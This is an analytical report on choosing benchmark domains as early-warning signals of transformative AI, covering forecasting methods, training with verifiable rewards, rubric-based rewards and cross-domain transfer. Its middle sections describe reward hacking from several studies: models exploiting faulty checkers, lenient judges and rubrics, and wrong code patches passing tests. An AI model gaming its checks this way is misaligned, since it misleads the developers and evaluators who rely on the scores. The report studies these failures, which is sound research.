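# Choosing Bellwether Domains for Early Warning of Transformative AI

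## What a bellwether domain is and how to judge one

A bellwether domain is a field of tasks that forecasters watch because they expect progress in it to precede and signal wider capability in artificial intelligence (AI). The usual candidates are mathematics, coding, scientific research and long autonomous tasks. Early warning matters because governments and companies can prepare for a large change they see coming, and some harms may be too great to repair afterwards.

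The large change at issue is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other writers define it differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, allow that a system could transform society without having human-level cognitive abilities. The definition matters more to people who expect the change sooner. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the evaluation organisation METR, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for somebody who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The research group Convergence Analysis also distinguishes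 the date on which somebody develops transformative AI from the date on which it transforms society.

### Measuring progress in a domain

In this report, a domain is a family of tasks that draw on similar knowledge and that people judge by similar standards. Researchers usually measure progress in a domain with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They give the same benchmark to one model after another and compare the scores. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it no longer measures progress. Models may still be improving in the domain at that point, but a good model and a much better one get nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic study of this problem.

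A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, classes benchmarks as potential leading indicators, because a model has to be capable of a task before anyone adopts it for that task. Evidence from inside AI companies, such as who they hire and the size of the tasks they give AI systems, lags but reflects real use, which benchmark scores do not. Cotra, in an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, wants some real-world measure before anyone sounds an alarm, and regards observed productivity as the ultimate one. That is a reasonable standard of proof, but waiting for it gives up some of the warning a benchmark might have given.

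### Two outcomes that a warning might concern

The phrase "transformative AI" covers two outcomes that could arrive years apart. In one, AI takes over the work of improving AI, which speeds up AI progress. In the other, AI takes over a large share of work across the economy.

Cotra distinguishes three thresholds of automation by asking how far a sector's output would fall if every human were removed from it. In every major sector the answer has always been 100%. Farming, for example, would stop without people to run the tractors. A sector reaches "adequacy" when the fall would first be less than 100%. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Planned Obsolescence applies these thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories, power plants and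 everything else that AI systems run on. Cotra expects research to cross them first.

Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about how soon the second outcome would follow. Some found it self-evident that AI capable of doing AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected each new field to need its own costly round of data gathering. Much of the disagreement was about sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and about how far a field depends on serial experiments, in which each trial must finish before anyone can design the next. If AI systems learn from little data and can practise in simulation, the gap between the two outcomes could be short. Otherwise there would be a lag, perhaps long enough for governments to respond.

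The best indicator for one outcome may therefore be a poor one for the other. Coding skill, for example, is much closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory than to running a mine. Even a benchmark designed to measure economically useful work can be a poor leading indicator of economic effects. OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to build GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks from across the US economy. Shortly after the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted as of February 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) concluded that GDPval was falling short as a leading indicator. Epoch's explanation is that a test must consist of clean, closed-ended tasks for researchers to run it quickly and often, while real jobs are messier. That seems right, but the conclusion about GDPval may be premature. A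 leading indicator should change before the outcome does, so unless someone has stated the expected lead time in advance, observers can't tell a long lead from a false alarm.

### Why one domain might move before another

If models master domain A some years before capability B appears, A may have helped to cause B. Coding is the standard example, since AI research consists largely of writing and running code. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a path on which AI first augments programming, then works more autonomously, and eventually becomes capable of scientific discovery. One thought that a model "really good at coding" would already be most of the way to machine-learning research. These answers describe a mechanism, but they are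 expectations, and they come from the minority of the 182 invited researchers who agreed to talk.

A and B may instead share a cause. If larger training runs improve an ability that both require, and B requires more of it than A does, then progress in A is evidence that the common cause is at work, much as a falling barometer is evidence of the low pressure that brings a storm. The inference holds as long as the common cause drives progress in both. Once a developer starts training specifically for A, scores in A can rise without changing the prospects for B.

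A may also come first merely because it is easier. If the method that solves A goes no further, B has to wait for a different idea, and the date of A doesn't help predict the date of B. Only a causal link or a shared cause supports a forecast. An easier task shares a cause with a harder one when a single growing ability will solve both in time, but a forecaster needs some independent reason to believe that it will. The participants that Toner and colleagues describe disagree partly about this. Those who expect slow progress suspect that the tasks AI now automates are unusually easy to delineate and assess, so that fast progress on them is only "rapid progress towards hitting the next wall".

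Board games are the historical example of a misleading bellwether. Chess looked like a good stand-in for thinking because anyone can see who has won and playing well seemed to require reasoning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions, but the system could not have drafted a letter or planned a journey. AI has now reached what Cotra calls supremacy in chess, meaning that a human partner no longer helps the computer, but in farming it has not even reached adequacy on the same scale.

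Go is a less clear case. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, and developers later used both to build language models. Progress in go therefore arguably shared a cause with later progress in language models. But AlphaGo could only play go, and its victory gave forecasters no way to estimate how soon general ability would follow.

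### The canaries method

In hindsight, chess clearly lacked a causal link. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a procedure for looking for such links in advance. They call a milestone a "canary", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, if achieving it suggests that many others will follow. The procedure starts from one chosen event, because a canary for the automation of half of all jobs may not be a canary for human-level AI. It then has three steps.

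1. Experts name the milestones on the way to the event. They should come from several fields, and the organisers should ask each of them something they know from their own work: a machine-learning researcher about the limits of the methods they use every day, a psychologist about human capacities that machines lack.
2. The experts map how the milestones depend on one another. They draw a causal graph in which each milestone is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. Where they disagree they discuss it, and if that fails they vote.
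3. They pick out the canaries. These are the nodes with the most outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks, where a single milestone blocks the way to an important later one.

To illustrate the method, the two researchers chose high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. They drew on interviews with 25 experts, including nine who worked in machine learning as well as philosophers, cognitive psychologists and a specialist in animal cognition. The experts answered questions such as "what do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" The researchers restated the answers as more than thirty milestones still to be achieved, from object permanence (knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight) to causal reasoning.

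*Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper by Cremer and Whittlestone, presented the first version of the map, in which two candidates stood out. One was symbol-like representation, the ability to break what a system perceives into abstract, separate parts that it can recombine. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and revise it when new information comes in. The 2021 version added a third, the ability to posit things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. Mathematical reasoning is also on the map, but as one of the abilities that symbol-like representation would enable. If the map is right, a jump in mathematical ability would matter more as evidence that a more basic ability had already arrived than for anything mathematics itself makes possible.

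The map may well be wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone drew it without the panel of experts that their method calls for, and they present it as one of many possible mappings. The milestones keep each interviewee's wording, so several may be the same problem under different names. The researchers also provided no test for whether a system has "flexible memory", though they suggested designing such tests as follow-up work. The method also assumes a time lag between the canary and what follows, and they concede that some canaries could lead to later milestones very quickly. They would accept a fair number of false positives because wasted monitoring does less harm than a missed warning. That makes sense for deciding what to watch, but it is a weaker policy for deciding when to act, because each false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next.

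### Criteria for a good milestone

The canaries method helps to find candidates, which a forecaster then has to turn into observable milestones. Steve Newman's *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a Second Thoughts essay from when GPT-4 was the leading model, gives four criteria for a milestone. It should be clearly defined and straightforward to evaluate. It should relate to something important, such as a crucial missing capability or an effect on the economy. It should directly measure what the forecaster wants to know, not a proxy that correlates with it in humans but may not in AI. It should also have no degenerate solutions, which are ways to satisfy the milestone's wording without achieving what it was meant to test.

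Chess failed the third criterion. The bar exam did too, because GPT-4 could pass it while lacking the memory and reliable reasoning that legal practice requires. Newman illustrates the fourth with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book that a computer program wrote in 1984 and that was probably published because its author was a novelty. The milestone "first book by an AI" would have been met then, with no bearing on whether a machine could write a good book.

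The criteria can conflict. Tasks with real economic stakes are better protected against hollow successes, but they are harder to score and they change over time. If the milestone is the share of open requests on software projects that an AI can resolve, the score could stay flat even as AI improves, because AI will clear the requests it can handle and leave the ones it cannot.

From these sources come five tests, which the later sections apply to each domain in turn:

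- Lead time: how long before the outcome does the domain move, and does that leave time to act? Any delay in publication comes off the total. AI companies choose when to announce scores, which is why Cotra would like them to report their best internal results on a fixed calendar, say every three months.
- Causal link: does progress in the domain help to produce the outcome, or at least share a cause with it?
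- False-alarm rate: how likely is the same progress if the outcome is still far off?
- Room before saturation: can the measure still distinguish a better model from a worse one, and for how much longer?
- Resistance to being trained for: can a developer raise the score without raising the wider ability? The domains that are easiest to score are exposed here, since a cheap automatic check can serve as a training signal as well as a test.

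### How far a signal should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the false-alarm rate carries so much weight. Let "near" mean that transformative AI will arrive within some stated period. Then:

P(near | signal) = P(signal | near) × P(near) ÷ P(signal)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that the outcome is near, and a signal appears 90% of the time if it is near and 60% of the time if it is not. Out of 1,000 imagined worlds, the outcome is near in 100, and 90 of those show the signal. Of the other 900, 540 also show it. Seeing the signal therefore raises the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 90 in 630, or about 14%. If the signal appeared in only 10% of the worlds where the outcome is not near, there would be 90 false alarms and 90 true ones, and the estimate would rise to 50%.

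| | Frequent false alarms | Rare false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the signal if the outcome is near | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the signal if it is not | 60% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 9 |
| Estimate after the signal appears | 14% | 50% |
| Estimate if the signal fails to appear | 2.7% | 1.2% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the signal is if the outcome is near than if it is not. In the bottom row of the table, a signal with frequent false alarms hardly raises the estimate when it appears, but its absence cuts the estimate by almost three quarters. An easy domain can therefore be worth watching for reassurance even when it is nearly useless as a warning.

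The percentages in this example are invented. Real ones have to come from judgement, because transformative AI has never happened and nobody can count how often a signal has preceded it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to collect such judgements systematically in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 24 people, most of them specialists in AI or existential risk, about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers. Eight "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction, then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their view. A question's value of information is the size of that shift multiplied by the event's likelihood, so an alarming event that will almost certainly never occur scores low.

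Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. Even so, the best question in the comparison, whatever its resolution date, would resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, and most would resolve less than 2%, which is one reason to combine several signals. The sample was small, and extinction is a different outcome from economic transformation, so the figures do not carry over directly. The ranking does point to a difficulty for any early-warning scheme, because the top question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. Such an event would change almost anyone's forecast, but it would come far too late to serve as early warning.

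## How cheap checking decides which domains advance first

Language models have improved fastest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check much of the work. Automatic checking contributes to this progress through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method in which a model attempts problems and an automatic check decides which attempts to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on the effects of faulty checks, credits the model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular.

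### The training loop

When RLVR begins, the model has already learned from a large body of text and can produce a plausible attempt at most problems. The developer supplies a stock of problems, each with an answer key or a set of tests. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. They differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. A program checks each attempt and assigns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
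3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the model so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number that researchers call the advantage. In the most common version of the method:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every step in the two successful attempts becomes more likely, including steps that didn't help. Over many problems this effect mostly cancels out, because useless steps appear in failures about as often as in successes.

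If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight pass. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight, and at 0.1% the chance falls below 1%. Developers therefore need problems near the limit of what the model can do, and for hard problems they need many attempts. They can afford thousands of attempts if each check costs a fraction of a cent, but not if each takes an expert an afternoon.

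A run of failures may also mean that the checker is broken. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from the developers of a family of open models, describes how this can happen. If the reference solution and the checker derive the answer in the same way, they can share a mistake, and the checker will then reject every correct answer. Such bugs were the leading cause of false zeros in the developers' task set. Forecasters can likewise be misled if they take a zero score as proof that a task is beyond current AI.

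### What an unreliable checker does

A checker's error rate matters far more on problems the model can barely solve. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 2% are right. A checker that passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones would reward 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so about 71% of the rewards would be mistaken. If half the attempts were right, the same checker would reward 500 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and under 5% of the rewards would be mistaken.

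Even 71% need not ruin the training. Right answers are always rewarded and wrong ones only one time in twenty, so on average the adjustments still favour right answers. Gupta and Joshi multiply the strength of the training signal by 1 minus the rate of wrongly passed answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. Here that factor is 0.95, so the signal is only slightly weaker than with a perfect checker. In one experiment they review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a small model still rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. Another small model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance for these errors varies.

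Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse than random ones, which give it nothing to learn. If the 5% of mistakes all fall on answers that contain a certain word, the word earns a reward every time, and training makes it more common. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, a team built a checker that passed wrong answers containing "python". The trained model got 0.6% of its answers right, against 85.6% with a sound checker. Another team used a language model as the judge, and it tended to reward answers that opened as if they were about to reason. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

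Researchers call this reward hacking. The exact figures may not hold for the strongest models, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used models from one family, Qwen, and few of those models were large.

### A scale of checkability

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a good check to track whether an answer is correct, use far fewer resources than producing the answer, and remain reliable when a model trains against it. The usual kinds of check vary widely in how well they meet these three conditions. This table lists them roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

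| Kind of check | Typical cost | Main weakness | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Computer time | The formal statement may not match the intended problem | Mathematics, some software |
| Numerical answer | Almost nothing | Rejects unusual formats and ignores bad reasoning | Mathematics, theoretical science |
| Software tests | Computer time | Pass programs that fail in untested cases | Coding |
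| Rubric scored by a model | Several calls to a model | Credits things the answer does not contain | Medicine, written research |
| Expert judgement | Hours of skilled time | Experts disagree and are scarce | Software design, scientific papers |
| Real-world outcome | Weeks to years | Luck and outside events hide the cause | Experimental science, management |

Checks further down the table are not always less reliable. A real-world outcome is often what people care about, and the easier checks are substitutes for it. But real-world outcomes arrive late and infrequently.

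Automatic checks err in different directions. According to Gupta and Joshi, answer-matching programs almost never pass a wrong answer in mathematics, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers there and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Software tests tend to be too lenient. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* counts program execution among the few checks that meet all three conditions. That seems too generous, because running a program shows only what it does on the chosen inputs.

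Formal proof comes closest to fully mechanical checking. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, but a person or a model may have written the wrong statement to prove. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, describes a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth drops sharply once nobody can check the reward mechanically.

Mathematics is the easiest domain to check, at least when the question has already been posed. It is harder to judge which questions and concepts are worth having. In *Grant Sanderson*, his 2026 interview with the mathematics educator, Dwarkesh Patel points out that it took about a century for the value of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to become clear. Coding ranks just below mathematics, because tests can show that a program works but not that other people will be able to maintain it. Theoretical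 science ranks close to mathematics when a problem has a calculable answer, but much lower when the question is whether a theory fits nature.

Experimental science and business management are near the bottom. In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy gives three conditions that explain why. An AI can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. A laboratory can start over, but each trial takes materials and time. A company can't rerun last year with a different strategy, and a rise in profits may have little to do with the manager.

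Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, looked for this pattern across 22 domains. They counted 55 published systems in which an AI improves from its own scored attempts, and ranked the domains on five levels by the type of check available, from executable tests at the top to expert rubrics at the bottom. All but two of the systems were in the top three levels. Models' lack of knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain this. In law, economics, history, philosophy and clinical decisions, models score between 68 and 81 on knowledge tests, about as well as in some domains with many such systems. Across the 17 domains with comparable scores, the type of check still predicted the number of systems after controlling for knowledge. However, the count measures where researchers chose to build these systems, which is not quite the same as where AI improved.

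### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, put the idea in its best-known form. The ease of training AI on a task, Wei proposes, is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
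- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

Wei starts by comparing how long a task takes to solve with how long the solution takes to check. A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Fact-checking every statement in an essay, however, may take longer than writing it did. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

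A task's place on the scale can change. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance turns a slow check into a quick one that can be reused for every later attempt. If enough money is at stake, developers have a reason to do this work even in fields where checking is hard. A forecaster could therefore watch for good new checkers as well as good scores, because the checkers have to come before the scores.

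The "law" is better read as a rule of thumb, because it has no unit of verifiability and any failure can be excused by saying the task was not "possible to solve". Easy checking is also not enough by itself, as the eight failed attempts showed, because the model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from a check. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would have struggled to become popular, which weakens the evidence considerably.

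### Benchmarks over-sample the fast domains

If researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to score, they will mostly measure the domains where training works best. Easy checking therefore makes those domains more visible, in addition to speeding up actual progress in them.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured the second bias. They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations in a US government database. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Management received 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, even though 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to convenience, since benchmark designers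 favour fields with clear instructions and easily verified rewards. Measures other than employment could also be sensible, because better software helps people in many other jobs, but it is hard to see how any of them would justify giving legal work only 0.3% of the examples.

Average benchmark gains could overstate AI progress if easily checked tasks make up a larger share of benchmarks than of actual work. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI gains 30 points a year on easily checked tasks and 5 points on everything else. If easily checked tasks make up 80% of benchmarks but 20% of actual work, the average benchmark gain is 25 points a year, while the gain weighted by work is 10.

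Within a single field, too, the tasks that are easiest to check tend to advance first. Tan and colleagues compared six pairs of benchmarks, each with one test of knowledge and one of practice, and the practice scores were 35 to 83 points lower. Most of the pairs compare the best published scores of different systems, some of them old, so the size of the gap is only approximate. Still, a multiple-choice biology exam covers only the parts of biology that can be tested that way.

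Benchmarks can also shape training. Patel argues in the Sanderson interview that benchmarks and training environments are not fundamentally different. If that is right, a field without benchmarks is short of training material as well as measurements. A forecaster who sees no progress in management should first check whether anyone has been measuring it.

### Hilton's forecast

In mid-2025, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center turned the argument into a forecast in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. Hilton saw a serious possibility that AI would become vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years. For several years it might still do worse than people at most white-collar jobs, with the world economy growing by less than 10% a year. The forecast leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

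By Hilton's standard, a "vastly superhuman" AI should respond to a problem within a couple of hours with a formal proof or disproof, if a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years.

Researchers have built superhuman AI with relatively little effort for games that a computer can score. In mathematics, a fixed set of human solutions can't take a model far past human ability, so Hilton thinks two more ingredients are needed, both of which seemed within reach. One is a way to generate varied problems at finely graded levels of difficulty. The other is a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematical prose into formal language, so that a computer can check work that no human could have produced.

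Most jobs, by contrast, have fuzzy goals, and useful feedback may take months to arrive. Hilton expects AI to keep improving at them anyway, partly through transfer from training on checkable tasks, and expects companies to pay for slow, expensive feedback where that isn't enough. Setting this up could take several years, hence the estimated lag of two to five years or more. That estimate is a judgement about how long such projects take, not a calculation. As a rough cross-check, Hilton put AI companies' revenue at about 0.01% of world output. If it grew tenfold every four years, it would reach around 1% by 2033.

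Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned the need for translation. AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Greenblatt guessed that their developers had used AI that could robustly check proofs written in ordinary prose. Human mathematicians mostly improved that way too. If this is the easiest route to superhuman mathematics, and the same kind of checking works in other fairly easy domains such as software engineering, AI would also become very capable in those domains. Some of them matter much more to the economy and to AI research than pure mathematics.

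Hilton agrees that formal translation probably did not produce the Olympiad results, but thinks the training still relied on known answers, which are not available beyond the human level. Hilton also expects easily checked software tasks to keep pace with mathematics. The remaining disagreement is over how well robust checking can extend to tasks that are harder to check, and Hilton thinks most of the economy's tasks are too hard to check for it to help soon. Another reply in the same discussion raises a bigger problem for the forecast, which assumes that AI does not speed up its own development. If AI could fully automate research engineering, that assumption would be false, and AI progress might be about three times as fast.

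Hilton's four-to-eight-year window doesn't open until 2029, which now looks too cautious. About a year after the original post, Hilton wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that "if anything, I was underestimating the pace of progress". In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, said that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do, in an interview for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. That year an OpenAI model also disproved the unit distance conjecture, an open problem about points in a plane that Patel and Sanderson discuss in their interview.

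The event has probably not happened yet by Hilton's definition, though. The definition requires an answer within hours to almost any problem that a person could solve in ten years, and a list of famous successes doesn't show how often the same systems fail. A fixed list of problems is a better test. In September 2026 Epoch AI released one, FrontierMath Erdős, which its *AI in math* page describes as 68 significant problems that were still open the month before. An AI has to prove or disprove each problem in Lean within a set budget. The match to Hilton's definition is imperfect, because some of the problems might take a person much longer than ten years.

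The forecast of a lag can't be scored yet. Late 2026 looks like the world Hilton described, in which AI produces astonishing mathematics while people still do most office work, but the lag can't be measured until AI does most office work too. Early success in mathematics doesn't make a long lag more likely, because whatever sped up mathematics may be speeding up other domains too.

### Whether hard-to-check domains are catching up

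Much depends, then, on whether developers can build workable checks for work with no single right answer. The leading attempt is the rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. In the simplest version, a second model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

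reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, "the answer is correct". The rest of the training loop stays as it was.

The best version of rubric-based training, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score, beat training on a judge's direct rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, rubrics that the model had written from reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them. Using a judge that compared each response with the reference answer led to a score of 31.7%. So much of the benefit came from already having a good answer, which is missing at the frontier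 of a field.

Another problem with the HealthBench result is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the final test, so a model that had learned to write what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have looked better on both. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, with three of the same authors, tested for this. It trained a small model with one judge and re-marked the model's responses with a panel of three much stronger judges. It then counted how many of the model's credits for newly satisfied criteria were rejected by all three panel judges.

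With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of rejected credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Typically, the judge had given full credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a claim. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

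This is encouraging up to a point, because judges improve as models do, but a better judge can't repair a bad rubric. When the panel compared responses without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the strong judge. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise, because most of the criteria rewarded it for including things. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) records a single, starker example of a rubric penalising honesty. The evidence did not support any definite answer, but an automatically written rubric gave a confident false answer 64 more points than an honest one.

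Some researchers are changing the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also finds that models exploit rubrics under the standard training method, and proposes a one-line change that stops the reward from being a fixed target. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge alongside the model and the source of its questions. This raised two models' average scores on open-ended tasks by about 11 and 10 points, while an earlier method that rewards agreement with the majority answer raised them by about 3 and 2.

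Those are large gains, but language models also score the main open-ended tests that J-Zero used, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that reached an 89.6% win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing section by producing outputs that fooled the stronger judge as well. So the evidence is good that hard-to-check skills respond to this kind of training, but much weaker that they are closing the gap with mathematics.

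Stronger evidence would have to come from judges who played no part in the training. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests using judges from professions in which people already judge each other's work. For example, the official Olympiad judges marked AI proofs in 2025 by the same criteria as human ones. An AI could also submit an article to a law review or enter a short-story competition. Such tests are slow and produce few data points, but a model has much less chance to practise against the judges.

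## Whether training in one domain improves others

Hilton's forecast assumes that training on mathematics and code will somewhat improve performance in jobs that are hard to check. Researchers use "transfer" to mean improvement in one domain caused by training in another. If transfer is strong, an advance in an easily checked domain is a warning of progress elsewhere, because it helps cause that progress. Otherwise, progress in every other domain has to wait for training in that domain.

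### How a transfer experiment works

Researchers train several copies of one model, each on a single domain, usually with RLVR, keeping the number of problems and the other settings the same. They test every copy and the untrained original in every domain. Subtracting the original's scores from each copy's scores gives a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal cells show how much each domain gained from its own training, and the other cells show transfer.

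Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too, but this correlation may only reflect a shared cause, such as larger training runs. A transfer experiment can test whether training in one domain improves the other, because it compares copies of a model that differ only in what they were trained on. If the copy trained on mathematics does better at coding, and the difference is too large to be chance, the mathematics training caused it. The experiment doesn't show what the model learned, though. It may have learned to reason better, or only to put its answers in the format the marking program accepts.

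### Mathematics gains from almost everything

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on one category of problem at a time. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 percentage points, from 23.8% to 45.6%, even though the model stayed poor at games. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as search and optimisation, raised its algebra score by 29.1 points and its geometry score by 22.3. Training on algebra raised its score on algorithmic tasks by 7.2 points and on games by only 0.8. A few effects were slightly negative. The published table has results in only 16 of its 32 cells, so it can't show which category helps the others most.

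In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how training in each of four domains affected test scores in all four. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 problems per domain. The table shows the change in test score, in percentage points, from the first training step to the last.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
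|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose 18 to 24 points with training in other domains, nearly as much as with training in mathematics itself. Logic scores rose 77 points with training in logic, but at most 13 with training in any other domain. Puzzle scores rose 27 points with training on puzzles and less than 4 with any other training.

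Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, had already found a similar split across six domains. Mathematics, coding and science improved readily with training in other domains, while logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output needed training of their own. Both teams suspect that this is because models are trained on a great deal of mathematics before reinforcement learning starts, so almost any practice at reasoning brings out an ability they already have. Cheng's team also found that scores on harder tests improved less with outside training than scores on easier tests in the same domain, which fits this explanation. If it is right, transfer is less likely to take a model beyond what it has already partly learned.

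A domain that gains from training in any other domain is a sensitive indicator, but training in it may not improve the others much. In the table, training on the other three domains raised mathematics scores by about 21 points on average, while training on mathematics raised scores in the other three by about 7. Mathematics scores will tend to rise whenever a developer improves almost any kind of reasoning training, so they will probably reflect a general advance. But they will also rise when the developer has only trained on puzzles, which makes false alarms more likely. An unexpected rise in a domain like logic, without any training on logic, would be rarer and more informative, but outsiders seldom know what a company has trained on.

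The value in a cell of the matrix can also depend on the order in which a model is trained on the two domains. When the researchers trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they trained on mathematics first, the science score reached 40.8%.

### When the gain is only a change of format

Most of these tests use a program to find the final answer in the model's text and compare it with the answer key. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which an untrained model and its trained successor both correctly choose option B. The untrained model writes "The correct answer is B", while the trained one puts the letter in a box, which its mathematics training had rewarded. A program that reads only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct.

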